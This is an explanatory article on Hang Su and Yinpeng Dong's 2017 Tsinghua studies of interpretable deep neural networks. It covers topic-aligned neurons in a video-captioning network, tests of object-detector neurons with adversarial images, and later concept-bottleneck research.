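# Hang Su's early work on interpretable deep neural networks

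## The researchers and the problem they took up

Hang Su (苏航) is a machine-learning researcher in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2017 he and a few Tsinghua colleagues published two papers on how deep neural networks, the layered systems that by then dominated image recognition, work internally. In the first, they trained a video-captioning network so that its internal units lined up with the topics people mention when they describe a video. In the second, they used deliberately altered pictures to check whether units that seem to recognise objects really do, and then retrained the networks. Yinpeng Dong was first author of both papers.

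### The group

Su came to interpretability from other parts of computer vision. He earned all three of his degrees in electronic engineering at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, finishing his doctorate in 2014. The earliest papers listed on Tsinghua University's page *Hang Su* concern crowd behaviour and the outlines of cells in microscope images. The page gives his fields as trustworthy and explainable machine learning, computer vision and reinforcement learning. It lists him as an assistant professor, but it is presumably older than a second Tsinghua page, which lists him as an associate professor, as does the biography *Hang Su* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. According to the ITU biography, he has written over 100 papers and chairs the IEEE 7018 working group, which deals with the safety and trustworthiness of pretrained generative models.

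Hang Su is easy to confuse with other researchers. The computer-science bibliography dblp files him as "Hang Su 0006" and lists ten others with the same name. The main paper on ImageNet, the image collection that much of this research relies on, also lists an "H. Su" as an author, but that is Hao Su. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) gives his first name in full in its references.

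Dong's CV dates his bachelor's degree to June 2017 and the start of his doctorate to that September, so he was still an undergraduate when the video paper first appeared in March. On 5 July he presented it in a session that Su hosted for the Vision And Learning Seminar, a Chinese webinar series. The announcement from VALSE (2017) introduces Dong as a first-year doctoral student in Tsinghua's TSAIL group, advised by Professor Jun Zhu. Zhu is a co-author of both studies. Bo Zhang, of the same department, is the fourth author of the video paper; he, Su, Zhu and Dong had already published together in 2016, on learning from partly labelled data. Fan Bao is the fourth author of the second paper. His email address there has the same form as Dong's and differs from Su's and Zhu's, which suggests that he was a student too.

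### Neurons, representations and the black box

An image-recognition network passes pixel values through a series of layers, each made up of units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is its activation. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the last layer's outputs match the labels on a large set of example images.

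Many of the layers in such a network are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations called a channel. Researchers usually count a whole channel as one neuron, since all its values come from the same weights and respond to the same kind of pattern. They can get a single number per image by taking, for example, the highest value in the grid. A layer's representation of an image, often written $\phi(x)$, consists of all the layer's activations for that image. AlexNet, a widely studied network from 2012, has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer. After a step that shrinks each grid to 6 by 6, the representation of one image is a list of 9,216 numbers.

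Anyone who has a neural network can read all of its adjustable parameters, but people still called networks black boxes because these numbers come without labels and there are far too many of them. AlexNet has about 62 million, according to Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) stress the practical problems in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*. Developers who don't know what a neuron has learned have to improve their models by trial and error. A driver can't find out why an autonomous car has reported an obstacle, and a radiologist can't fit an unexplained output into the usual guidelines for a diagnosis.

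Zhang and colleagues point out that interpretability had no agreed definition. They define it as the ability to give a human explanations in understandable terms. In the video paper, Dong and colleagues define it as the extent to which users can "understand and manipulate" the learned features. To manipulate features, a user needs more than an explanation and must be able to act on what a neuron stands for, for instance to correct an error.

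### Naming a neuron by the images that activate it

Before 2017 the common way to find out what a neuron had learned was to run many images through the network, pick out those that activated the neuron most, and name what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write this as

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

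where $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images the network did not see in training and $e_i$ picks out the $i$-th neuron. In practice one collects every image that comes close to the maximum. If they all contain a dog's face, the neuron counts as a dog-face detector.

Zhou and colleagues turned this into a systematic procedure. They used a network with AlexNet's design, trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. To find which part of a photograph mattered to a neuron, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with a different small patch covered, and recorded how much the neuron's activation changed. They then showed paid online workers the 60 images that activated each neuron most strongly, cut down to the relevant regions. The workers wrote down the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and placed the theme on a scale from simple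 colours and lines to objects and whole scenes. Each task included three deliberately wrong images to catch careless workers.

The result was surprising because the network was trained with labels for scenes, not objects. Even so, six neurons in the last convolutional stage each responded to a particular type of lamp. Fifteen responded to buildings and nine to people. Zhou and colleagues concluded that object detectors emerge by themselves when a network learns to classify scenes, since scenes are made of objects. However, they found that 115 of the 256 neurons in that stage did not detect objects.

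They also examined which objects get detectors, which bears on the later dispute. The number of neurons devoted to an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how useful it is for telling scenes apart. So the neurons tracked whatever helped the network choose the right output, and a neuron can do that without responding to the object as such. Sixty photographs of lamps that activate a neuron can't establish that it responds to lamps as such, because they don't show what else would activate it.

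Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a measurement. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which most labels mark individual pixels, covering objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron $k$ they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. The positions above the threshold form a mask $M_k$ on each image, and they compared this mask with the area $L_c$ that human labels assign to a concept $c$:

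$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The score is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over the images. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it altered the number of detectors while the ranking of networks stayed stable.

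Many neurons passed. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, while the last layer had more objects and parts. Human raters provided a rough check on the labels. For 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters agreed with an interpretation that people had written earlier. For those neurons, they accepted the automatic label 71% of the time and the human-written one 91% of the time. In the first layer, they accepted the automatic labels only 37% of the time.

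Bau and colleagues also had to answer an older objection. Szegedy and colleagues had tried replacing the single neuron $e_i$ in their formula with a random direction, a random weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The images that scored highest on the mixture looked just as coherent as those for a real neuron. If so, there is little point in naming individual neurons, since any arbitrary mixture could be named as easily. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 activations. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, so the network's accuracy stays the same. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison, which relied on looking at rows of pictures. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the study,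 keeps the conclusion that single units are more interpretable than expected by chance.

Su's group knew this work well. Bolei Zhou, an author of both studies, presented Network Dissection at the VALSE session where Dong spoke about the video paper. A month later, Su's group published a direct challenge to Zhou's work.

### Two complaints

The group's first complaint, which Dong and colleagues make in the video paper, is that existing methods begin only after training has finished. Such methods can explain a given network, but they can't produce one that is easier to explain, and they leave users with no practical way to correct its errors. Zhang and colleagues later made this the first division in their survey, between passive methods, which interpret a finished network, and active ones, which change the network's design or training to make it more interpretable. The complaint is fair to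 Network Dissection, although Bau and colleagues did compare training conditions and found, for example, that batch normalization, a common technique, seems to lower interpretability significantly. They measured this effect but did not train networks to be interpretable.

Dong, Su and colleagues' second complaint, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), was that researchers mostly interpreted correct predictions and paid little attention to why a network makes an error. This fits the work of Zhou and colleagues, who started from correctly classified photographs and stripped them down to the minimum the network needed to recognise the scene. It fits less well with studies of the most-activating images, which are chosen by activation alone, whatever the network predicts. The problem there is that nobody had looked at the errors separately.

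Ordinary errors are also not very informative. If a network mistakes a tabby cat for a tiger cat, the neurons involved may still be detecting the features they are named for. Dong and colleagues wanted errors in which the prediction has nothing to do with the picture, such as a cat classified as a school bus, and they could produce any number of these with adversarial images.

### Adversarial images

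An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect. In their best-known example, they took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ to each photograph $x$ such that $f(x + r) = l$, where $f$ is the network and $l$ is the label "ostrich". The altered photographs look the same as the originals, but AlexNet labels every one an ostrich.

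Ostrich is the target class here, the wrong answer that the attacker has chosen in advance. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) calls an attack non-targeted if the attacker accepts any wrong answer. Targeted attacks are more useful to the group because they give each image two known classes, the one a person sees and the one the network outputs, so researchers can test which of the two a neuron responds to.

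Adversarial images made against one network often fool another, a tendency known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on handwritten digits. Images that always fooled one small network also fooled a second network of a different size 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled the second network. This partial transfer ruled out the idea that adversarial images only exploit peculiarities of a single network. In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks learning similar boundaries between classes.

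Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes are enough. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs. If each of $n$ inputs shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that its weight favours, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. An image has many thousands of inputs, so the total can be large while each pixel hardly changes. This led them to a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

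$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the error, and the method moves every pixel by the same small amount in its direction.

Because the attack needed little computation, it made adversarial training practical as a defence. This method generates adversarial images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and adversarial images equal weight. On handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network remained highly confident in its remaining errors. The test images came from the same attack as the training images, so the result doesn't establish resistance to attacks in general. Goodfellow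 and colleagues also mention briefly that the retrained network's weights had become "significantly more localized and interpretable". Su's group later used adversarial training specifically to make networks interpretable.

### Dates

- March 2017: Dong, Su, Zhu and Zhang release the video-captioning study, which appears at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, that year.
- August 2017: Dong, Su, Zhu and Bao release the study that uses adversarial images to test neurons.
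- October 2017: Dong, Su, Zhu and four co-authors release the momentum paper, on a stronger way to make adversarial images that transfer.
- 2018: CVPR accepts the momentum paper and *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, by Yulong Wang, Su and Xiaolin Hu; Tsinghua University lists both as spotlight papers.
- January 2019: Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in a short version of *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, restate the problem as the "ambiguity" of neurons that respond to unrelated concepts.

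## Training neurons to match topics in video descriptions

To build interpretability into training, Dong and colleagues gave a network a second task alongside its main one. The main task was video captioning, in which a network describes a short clip in one sentence. They chose it because the data already include people's descriptions of what they notice in each video, so nobody had to label anything new. Their dataset, YouTubeClips, has 1,970 clips of everyday subjects such as sports and animals, each with about 40 English descriptions.

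Video captioning networks were also harder to interpret than the image classifiers that most earlier work had examined, because they have to combine information from many frames and some of their neurons respond to actions that unfold over time.

### From descriptions to topics

Individual words make poor labels for neurons because the vocabulary is large, any one video involves only a tiny part of it, and two people may describe the same thing in different words. Dong and colleagues therefore grouped the words into topics with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard statistical model of text. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. To generate each word in a document, the model draws a topic from the document's mixture, then draws a word from that topic. Researchers see only the words, so they fit the model by inferring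 the topics and mixtures that best account for them. Words that often occur in the same documents tend to end up in the same topic.

The researchers joined all the descriptions of each video into one document and used LDA to fit 100 topics. LDA topics come without names, so the researchers named them after their most probable words. For example, the top words for the topic they call "dog" are dog, tail, barking, wagging and small. They print ten of the topics, most of which are easy to recognise, though the top words for "walking" include "turtle" and those for "man" include "unique".

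Each video then gets a vector $\mathbf{s}$ of 100 entries. An entry is 1 if the topic occurs in the video's descriptions and 0 if it doesn't. LDA also estimates how much of a document each topic accounts for, but the group discarded these proportions because yes-or-no labels make it easier to match topics with neurons later.

### The network and its two losses

The network takes 28 evenly spaced frames from a clip. GoogLeNet, an existing image-recognition network whose parameters stay fixed, turns each frame into 1,024 numbers. These go into an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM runs through the frames in both directions, so its output for frame $i$, written $\mathbf{v}_i$, also depends on the frames before and after it. The entries of $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the activations of the neurons that the group wanted to make interpretable.

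A second LSTM, the decoder, generates the caption one word at a time. Before each word, an attention mechanism assigns a weight to every frame, and the decoder receives the weighted sum of the $\mathbf{v}_i$ along with the previous word. This lets the decoder rely mainly on the frames relevant to the next word.

For a video $\mathbf{x}$ with a human description $\mathbf{y}$, training minimises

$$L = -\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,\Big\| f\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_i\Big) - \mathbf{s}\,\Big\|^2$$

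The first term is the ordinary captioning loss, which is low when the network gives the human description a high probability. In the second term, the interpretive loss, the function $f$ computes a score for each topic from the activations averaged over all $n = 28$ frames. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between these scores and the entries of $\mathbf{s}$.

Suppose there are three topics (dog, cat and dancing) and the descriptions mention only a dog, so $\mathbf{s} = (1, 0, 0)$. If $f$ produces the scores $(0.8, 0.1, 0.3)$, the interpretive loss is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.14$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value the group used, this adds 0.014 to the total loss.

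Dong and colleagues chose a two-layer network for $f$ as a compromise between two extremes. If $f$ were the identity, which passes its input on unchanged, the loss would push the neurons to copy the topic vector, and they would carry little of the other information a caption needs. A very complex $f$ could recover the topics from almost any mixture of activations, so the loss could be low even if no single neuron stood for anything. The argument is plausible, but they don't compare the two-layer network with any other choice of $f$.

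They chose the $\lambda$ that performed best on 100 validation clips. Performance here presumably means caption quality, since they had no numerical measure of interpretability. A larger $\lambda$ might have made the neurons easier to interpret and the captions somewhat worse.

### Assigning a topic to a neuron

Even a two-layer $f$ combines many neurons, so after training it still isn't obvious which neuron goes with which topic. To find out, the group sets one neuron at a time to zero and checks how far each topic's score falls. For a topic $i$ that occurs in a video, they select the neuron

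$$j_i^* = \arg\max_j \big([f(\mathbf{v})]_i - [f(\mathbf{v}_{\setminus j})]_i\big)$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the average over frames and $\mathbf{v}_{\setminus j}$ is the same vector with neuron $j$ set to zero. In the example above, the score for "dog" is 0.8. If it falls to 0.2 without a certain neuron, that neuron's prediction difference is 0.6. If no other neuron makes a larger difference, this one gets the topic "dog" for that video. Repeating this over all the training videos gives one or more neurons for each topic.

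Dong and colleagues preferred this to collecting the images that most activate a neuron, because a still image can't show an action such as eating or playing. They note that Zintgraf and colleagues independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

A neuron can rank first for several topics. The group acknowledges this but keeps only one topic per neuron for simplicity. The label is therefore incomplete and can mislead, because someone who raises the activation of the "dog" neuron may also be strengthening the signal for other things it responds to.

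A second problem, which they don't discuss, is that the decoder never uses $f$. It works directly from the $\mathbf{v}_i$, and $f$ exists only to compute the interpretive loss and match neurons with topics. A neuron with a prediction difference of 0.6 matters for the topic score, but it may matter much less for whether the word "dog" appears in the caption.

### What the trained network could do

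The group trained on 1,200 clips and kept 670 for testing. As a baseline they trained the same network without the interpretive loss.

The evidence that the neurons became more interpretable consists of plots. For topics such as "dog" and "dance", the researchers averaged the activations over the test videos that contain the topic. In each plot, a few neurons stand out sharply with the interpretive loss but not in the baseline. Other plots follow single neurons through a video. In one, the "horse" neuron is inactive in the first frame, although the average over all frames still predicts the topic correctly. The videos were new to the network and the researchers say they picked the examples at random, so this is real evidence. But they don't count how many neurons have a clear topic, and they had no outside raters check the labels. Bau and colleagues' score for matching neurons with concepts,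 which appeared at the same conference, is an example of how interpretability could be measured.

The captions are easier to judge because BLEU and METEOR score them by their similarity to human descriptions. BLEU counts shared words and short phrases, and METEOR also counts matches between related words, such as synonyms.

| System | Input features | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no interpretive loss | Still frames | 0.416 | 0.295 |
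| With interpretive loss | Still frames | 0.446 | 0.297 |
| h-RNN | Still frames | 0.443 | 0.311 |
| h-RNN | Still frames and motion | 0.499 | 0.326 |

The interpretive loss improved BLEU noticeably but barely improved METEOR. Dong and colleagues describe the result as state of the art, which overstates it. Among systems that use only still-frame features, theirs has the highest BLEU score, 0.003 above h-RNN's, but h-RNN has a clearly higher METEOR score. When h-RNN also uses motion features, it scores well above their system on both metrics.

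More interestingly, the captions didn't get worse. The group had expected some conflict between interpretability and performance but found none at this value of $\lambda$. They report only one score per model, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.03 gain in BLEU a second training run would reproduce.

They also tested whether the features were useful for another task, recognising which of 11 actions a video shows. They froze the part of each captioning network that produces the $\mathbf{v}_i$, trained a small two-layer classifier on top with 800 videos, and tested it on another 800. Accuracy was 91.13% with the interpretive loss and 88.50% without it. A network of the same design, trained from random parameters on only the action videos, reached 90.13%.

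On 800 test videos, the first gap amounts to 21 videos and the second to 8. The group concludes that interpretable features are more general. A simpler explanation is that many topics are actions, such as walking and dancing, so the interpretive loss trains the network on something close to the new task. The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations, but it does rule out caption training alone as the cause, because the baseline had the same caption training and did worse than the network that started from scratch.

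### Correcting the network by hand

For the group, a main benefit of neurons with known topics was that an ordinary user could correct the network. If a caption leaves out something important, the user only has to name the missing topic. The correction then has two steps:

1. The system looks up the neurons assigned to that topic, computes their average activations in training videos that contain it, and adds these to the current activations. This changes $\mathbf{v}$ into $\mathbf{v}^*$, from which the decoder will probably write a better caption.
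2. To make the correction last, the system fine-tunes the encoder, the part of the network that turns frames into activations, so that it produces $\mathbf{v}^*$ without help.

The second step minimises

$$L_{human} = \|\mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}^*\|^2 + \mu\,\|\theta' - \theta\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{v}'$ is the output of the adjusted encoder, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are its parameters before and after. The second term keeps the parameters close to their old values, so that the network doesn't change too much for the sake of one video.

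The group took 20 test videos with inaccurate captions, cut each in half, corrected the network on the first half and captioned the second. They would have preferred to correct an error in one video and look for the same error in another, but their test set was too small and varied. The new caption was more accurate for 17 of the 20 videos. In one video, the network had missed a polar bear throughout, but it mentioned the bear in the second half after being corrected on the first.

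This encouraging result is the only direct evidence that the labelled neurons influence the captions. It is only weak evidence that corrections generalise, because the two halves of a video usually share the same animal, setting and lighting. An experiment of this kind can't establish Dong and colleagues' claim that similar errors will never occur in future data.

They also checked whether the corrections made other captions worse. After they corrected for the 20 videos in turn, BLEU on the test set was 0.449 and METEOR was 0.298, both slightly higher than before. So the corrections don't seem to have harmed the other captions much, though the small rise may come entirely from the 20 corrected videos, which were part of the test set.

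The experiment also lacks a control that raises the wrong neurons by the same amount. Without it, one can't tell how much of the improvement depends on the topic labels. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a control of this type for image classifiers, which shuffled the concept labels while keeping the number of edits per image the same. The paper concludes that the benefit depends on editing the right concepts.

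### Later training on named concepts

The group's next paper, from August 2017, cites the video study as an example of building semantic attributes into training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known later work on the idea, doesn't cite the video study and traces its approach to work from 2009 on recognising faces and animals.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have chosen, then uses only those predictions to produce its answer. For knee x-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. One of the training methods Koh and colleagues use minimises the error in the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts, much like the 2017 loss. In the video network, however, the topic scores are a side branch, so changing them has no effect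 on the caption, whereas a user of a bottleneck model can change the answer by changing a concept.

Koh and colleagues explain that models with concepts on a side branch don't support this kind of correction. The 2017 method avoids this problem by editing the neurons behind the topic scores, since the decoder uses those neurons, but it then depends on the imperfect matching of neurons with topics.

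Side branches do have an advantage in accuracy. When Koh and colleagues trained one for comparison, its error in identifying bird species was 16.2%, against 17.5% for a standard network and 19.9% for the best bottleneck model. This fits the improvement in captions in 2017, which the extra training signal may explain whether or not the neurons became easier to understand.

In the x-ray model, replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But correcting a model trained with too little weight on the concepts made it slightly worse. This is a reason to worry about choosing $\lambda$ for performance alone, as the 2017 group apparently did.

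Many variants followed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists 26 concept-based methods, 24 of which allow corrections while the model is in use. It also notes that concept labels can be expensive and incomplete. The video study avoided the expense by taking its topics from existing descriptions. Making corrections last, which was the purpose of the group's second step, also remained a problem. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) criticises ordinary corrections as single-use and adds a memory that stores them for similar cases, whereas the 2017 method changes the encoder.

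Recent results still look good when researchers supply the corrections. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only a written caption of an image. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes with the most errors, but the researchers took that concept from the correct class, so they already knew the answer. Koh and colleagues also took their corrections from the dataset's labels.

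Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people correct a model's concepts themselves. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 lay participants played blackjack, with advice from a concept bottleneck model. In the blackjack study, 52 participants could change the concepts, and 23 did. Players agreed with the model more often when they had made corrections (86.7%, against 77.1%), but neither study found a significant gain in accuracy from correcting concepts. Corrections often made the model's concepts more accurate, but its answers mostly didn't improve, except in the case of a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weight concepts differently than people do, so a person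 can correct a concept and still not get the answer they expect.

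## Testing and retraining neurons with adversarial images

In August 2017 the group turned from video captioning to image classifiers, and to the object detectors that Zhou, Bau and their colleagues had reported finding inside them. An adversarial image can make a network call a cat a school bus. Dong and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether the neurons still respond to the parts of the cat, with the mistake arising only in the final decision, or whether the neurons themselves no longer match what is in the picture. They concluded that the neurons no longer match the picture.

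### Half a million attack images

They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and made ten adversarial versions of each. Every version had to fool three networks at once: AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. For an image $x$ and a target class $y^*$, they searched for the image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\, d(x, x^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \ell\big(\mathbf{1}_{y^*}, f^{(i)}(x^*)\big)$$

The first term keeps $x^*$ close to the original. The second adds up how far each network $f^{(i)}$ is from answering $y^*$. An image that fools three networks is more likely to fool a fourth, so it reflects less of any one network's peculiarities. The targets were the ten classes that the networks rated least likely for that image. The attack almost always worked. None of the three networks got more than 0.32% of the altered images right.

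For each neuron, the researchers then compared the 1% of real images that activated it most (500 images) with the top 1% of adversarial images (5,000). Their main example is neuron 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16. On real images, it appears to detect bird heads. Its top adversarial images show many kinds of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. The neuron did not activate when an adversarial image actually showed a bird.

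### Scoring what a neuron prefers

To go beyond examples, the group needed a number for how much a neuron looks like an object detector. They reasoned that colours and textures turn up in many classes, while a bird's head turns up in only a few. So they recorded the fraction $p_j$ of a neuron's top real images that belong to each class $j$, and measured how concentrated these fractions are. They also wanted related classes to count as partly the same, since a neuron that responds to several breeds of dog is more specific than one that responds to dogs and cats. For this they used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree. If $d$ is the number of steps between two classes in the tree, the entry for that pair in a matrix $C$ is

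$$C_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad LC = p^{T} C\, p$$

LC stands for the level and consistency of the feature. The group set $\sigma = 1$. A neuron whose top images all come from one class scores 1. If they split evenly between two classes that are two steps apart in WordNet, such as tabby cat and kitty cat, the score is $0.25 + 0.25 + 2 \times 0.25 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.57$. For Persian cat and wolfhound, which are four steps apart, it is 0.50, about the same as for two unrelated classes. At this setting, WordNet distance therefore affects the score only for very closely related classes, and LC mostly measures how few classes a neuron's top images come from. LC also can't distinguish an object from a texture specific to one class, such as a zebra's stripes.

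Still, LC matches human judgment fairly well. Five volunteers each compared 2,000 random pairs of VGG-16 neurons, looking at nine top images per neuron, and chose the neuron in each pair that more consistently represented a higher-level concept. Their choices matched LC on 84% to 89% of the pairs. In one pair, a neuron for birds scored 0.17 and a neuron for yellow objects scored 0.05.

The top adversarial images give two more sets of fractions: $q$ for the classes the images really show, and $\tilde{q}$ for the target classes. The group compared each with $p$ using a cosine similarity:

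$$CS_1 = \frac{p^T C q}{\sqrt{p^T C p}\,\sqrt{q^T C q}}, \qquad CS_2 = \frac{p^T C \tilde{q}}{\sqrt{p^T C p}\,\sqrt{\tilde{q}^T C \tilde{q}}}$$

A neuron with a high $CS_1$ responds to the same things with or without an attack, while one with a high $CS_2$ responds to images the network gives the same label, whatever they show. As LC went up, $CS_1$ fell and $CS_2$ rose, so the neurons that looked most like object detectors tracked the network's wrong answers most closely. Some of this trend may be due to depth, because the group pooled neurons from all convolutional layers, and neurons with high LC are presumably more common in late layers, where an attack on the output has its largest effect.

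They also looked at whole representations in the last convolutional layer. The ratio $r_1$ is the average distance from an adversarial image to real images of its original class, divided by the average distance among those real images. The ratio $r_2$ is its average distance to real images of the target class, divided by the average distance between the two classes. An ordinary image would score about 1 on both. The adversarial images averaged 1.07 (AlexNet), 1.26 (VGG-16) and 1.34 (ResNet-18) on $r_1$, and 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76 on $r_2$, so they had moved away from their original class and towards the target.

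### Do the neurons detect objects?

Dong and colleagues concluded that neurons respond only to patches that recur in images of a class and help the network recognize that class, and that they "do not truly detect" objects or parts.

This goes further than the experiment allows. The attack searches for pixel changes that raise the output for a class such as "bird". If neuron 147 contributes to that output, raising its activation is an obvious way to succeed. Likewise, lowering its activation would help the attack push pictures of real birds towards other classes, as it did with all of those in the experiment. Even a neuron that detected bird heads perfectly in unaltered photographs could therefore produce the same results as a poor detector.

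In AlexNet and VGG-16, the attack had already changed the features in the layer the group examined, although three more layers follow it and the attack could have changed the prediction mainly in those. In ResNet-18, only an averaging step and one simple layer follow the examined layer, so some change was unavoidable, though not necessarily one this large. These early changes are a problem for anyone who wants to explain a prediction by listing the active neurons, because under attack the list will include a neuron for bird heads when there is no bird head in the picture.

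Later work gives more support to the idea of discriminative patches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial images to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but are brittle and make no sense to people. If neuron 147 responds to both a bird's head and a pattern of this kind, an attacker can activate it with the pattern alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers the milder hypothesis that many non-robust features are entangled with ones people recognise, such as a small but telling part of a dog's nose. In that case the neuron responds to something in the bird, but not to enough of it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial images may exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights instead of using such features.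 That seems less likely for the 2017 images, since each had to fool three networks.

### Retraining with a consistent loss

The group then fine-tuned the three networks to make their neurons respond to the same things with and without an attack. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and an adversarial version $x^*$, they minimised

$$\alpha\,\ell(\mathbf{1}_y, f(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\mathbf{1}_y, f(x^*)) + \beta\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|^2$$

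with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The first two terms are adversarial training as Goodfellow and colleagues had done it. The third is the consistent loss, which penalises the distance between the two representations in the last convolutional layer. The group added it because a correct label constrains only the output, and a network could reach the right answer from quite different features. That is a sensible reason, but they report no run without the third term, so it isn't clear how much it contributed. They produced the training images with a ten-step version of the fast gradient sign method, aimed at a target class.

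After retraining, $r_1$ was 0.98 to 0.99 and $r_2$ had risen to 0.87 to 0.92, both much closer to 1. $CS_1$ now stayed high and $CS_2$ low even for neurons with high LC scores. The top real and adversarial images for a neuron also showed similar things.

The table gives the percentage of images for which each network's first answer was correct, before and after retraining.

| Network | Ordinary images | The 500,000 attack images | One-step attack, ε = 1 | One-step attack, ε = 5 |
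|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.5 → 49.9 | 0.3 → 41.4 | 9.0 → 21.2 | 0.4 → 3.8 |
| VGG-16 | 68.2 → 62.8 | 0.3 → 45.7 | 15.1 → 47.7 | 2.0 → 10.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.4 → 64.2 | 0.0 → 46.4 | 4.4 → 20.7 | 0.6 → 3.6 |

Retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.1 to 5.4 percentage points. Dong and colleagues report a drop of 1% to 4% in their main text, but that figure counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses.

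A more serious problem is that the group appears to have tested the retrained networks on the same 500,000 images it had made against the original networks, since it describes no new set. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these images were no longer tailored to the networks under test. The one-step attack is a better test because it computes its images from the network it is attacking. At $\epsilon = 5$, which changes each pixel by at most 5 levels out of 255, it left the retrained networks with 3.6% to 10.2% accuracy. Even $\epsilon = 1$ cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 64.2% to 20.7%. Networks that fail this easily on fresh attack images probably also have neurons that fire for the wrong objects on those images. So the improvements in $r_1$, $r_2$ and the similarity scores are real for the old attack images, but they likely overstate how reliable the neurons had become.

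### Tracing a prediction back to neurons

With neurons that people could name, the group hoped to explain individual predictions. They again set one neuron at a time to zero, as in the video study, but now measured the change in the whole output:

$$PD_i = v^T C\, v, \qquad v = g(\phi(x)) - g(\phi(x)_{\setminus i})$$

Here $g$ is the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, and $C$ is the WordNet matrix. Because of $C$, a shift of probability between closely related classes counts for less than the same shift between unrelated ones. A user looks at the neurons with the largest differences and the images that usually activate them.

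In one example, the network labels an adversarial picture of a songbird called a bulbul as a moving van, and one of the most influential neurons is a bird neuron. Birds are odd evidence for a van, so the user can suspect an attack. According to the group, neurons that respond to the real object stand out in such cases because removing them makes the wrong class even more probable. Neurons that respond to the target class also stand out, since removing them may correct the mistake. The examples are persuasive illustrations, but the group didn't measure how often people catch errors this way, and the method depends on neurons keeping their meaning under attack.

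### The 2019 version

In the short version from January 2019, Dong and colleagues make a more careful claim that fits the evidence much better. They no longer deny that the neurons detect objects, and instead call the neurons ambiguous. A neuron can respond to parrots in natural images and still have "singular points", such as adversarial images, where it fires for something else.

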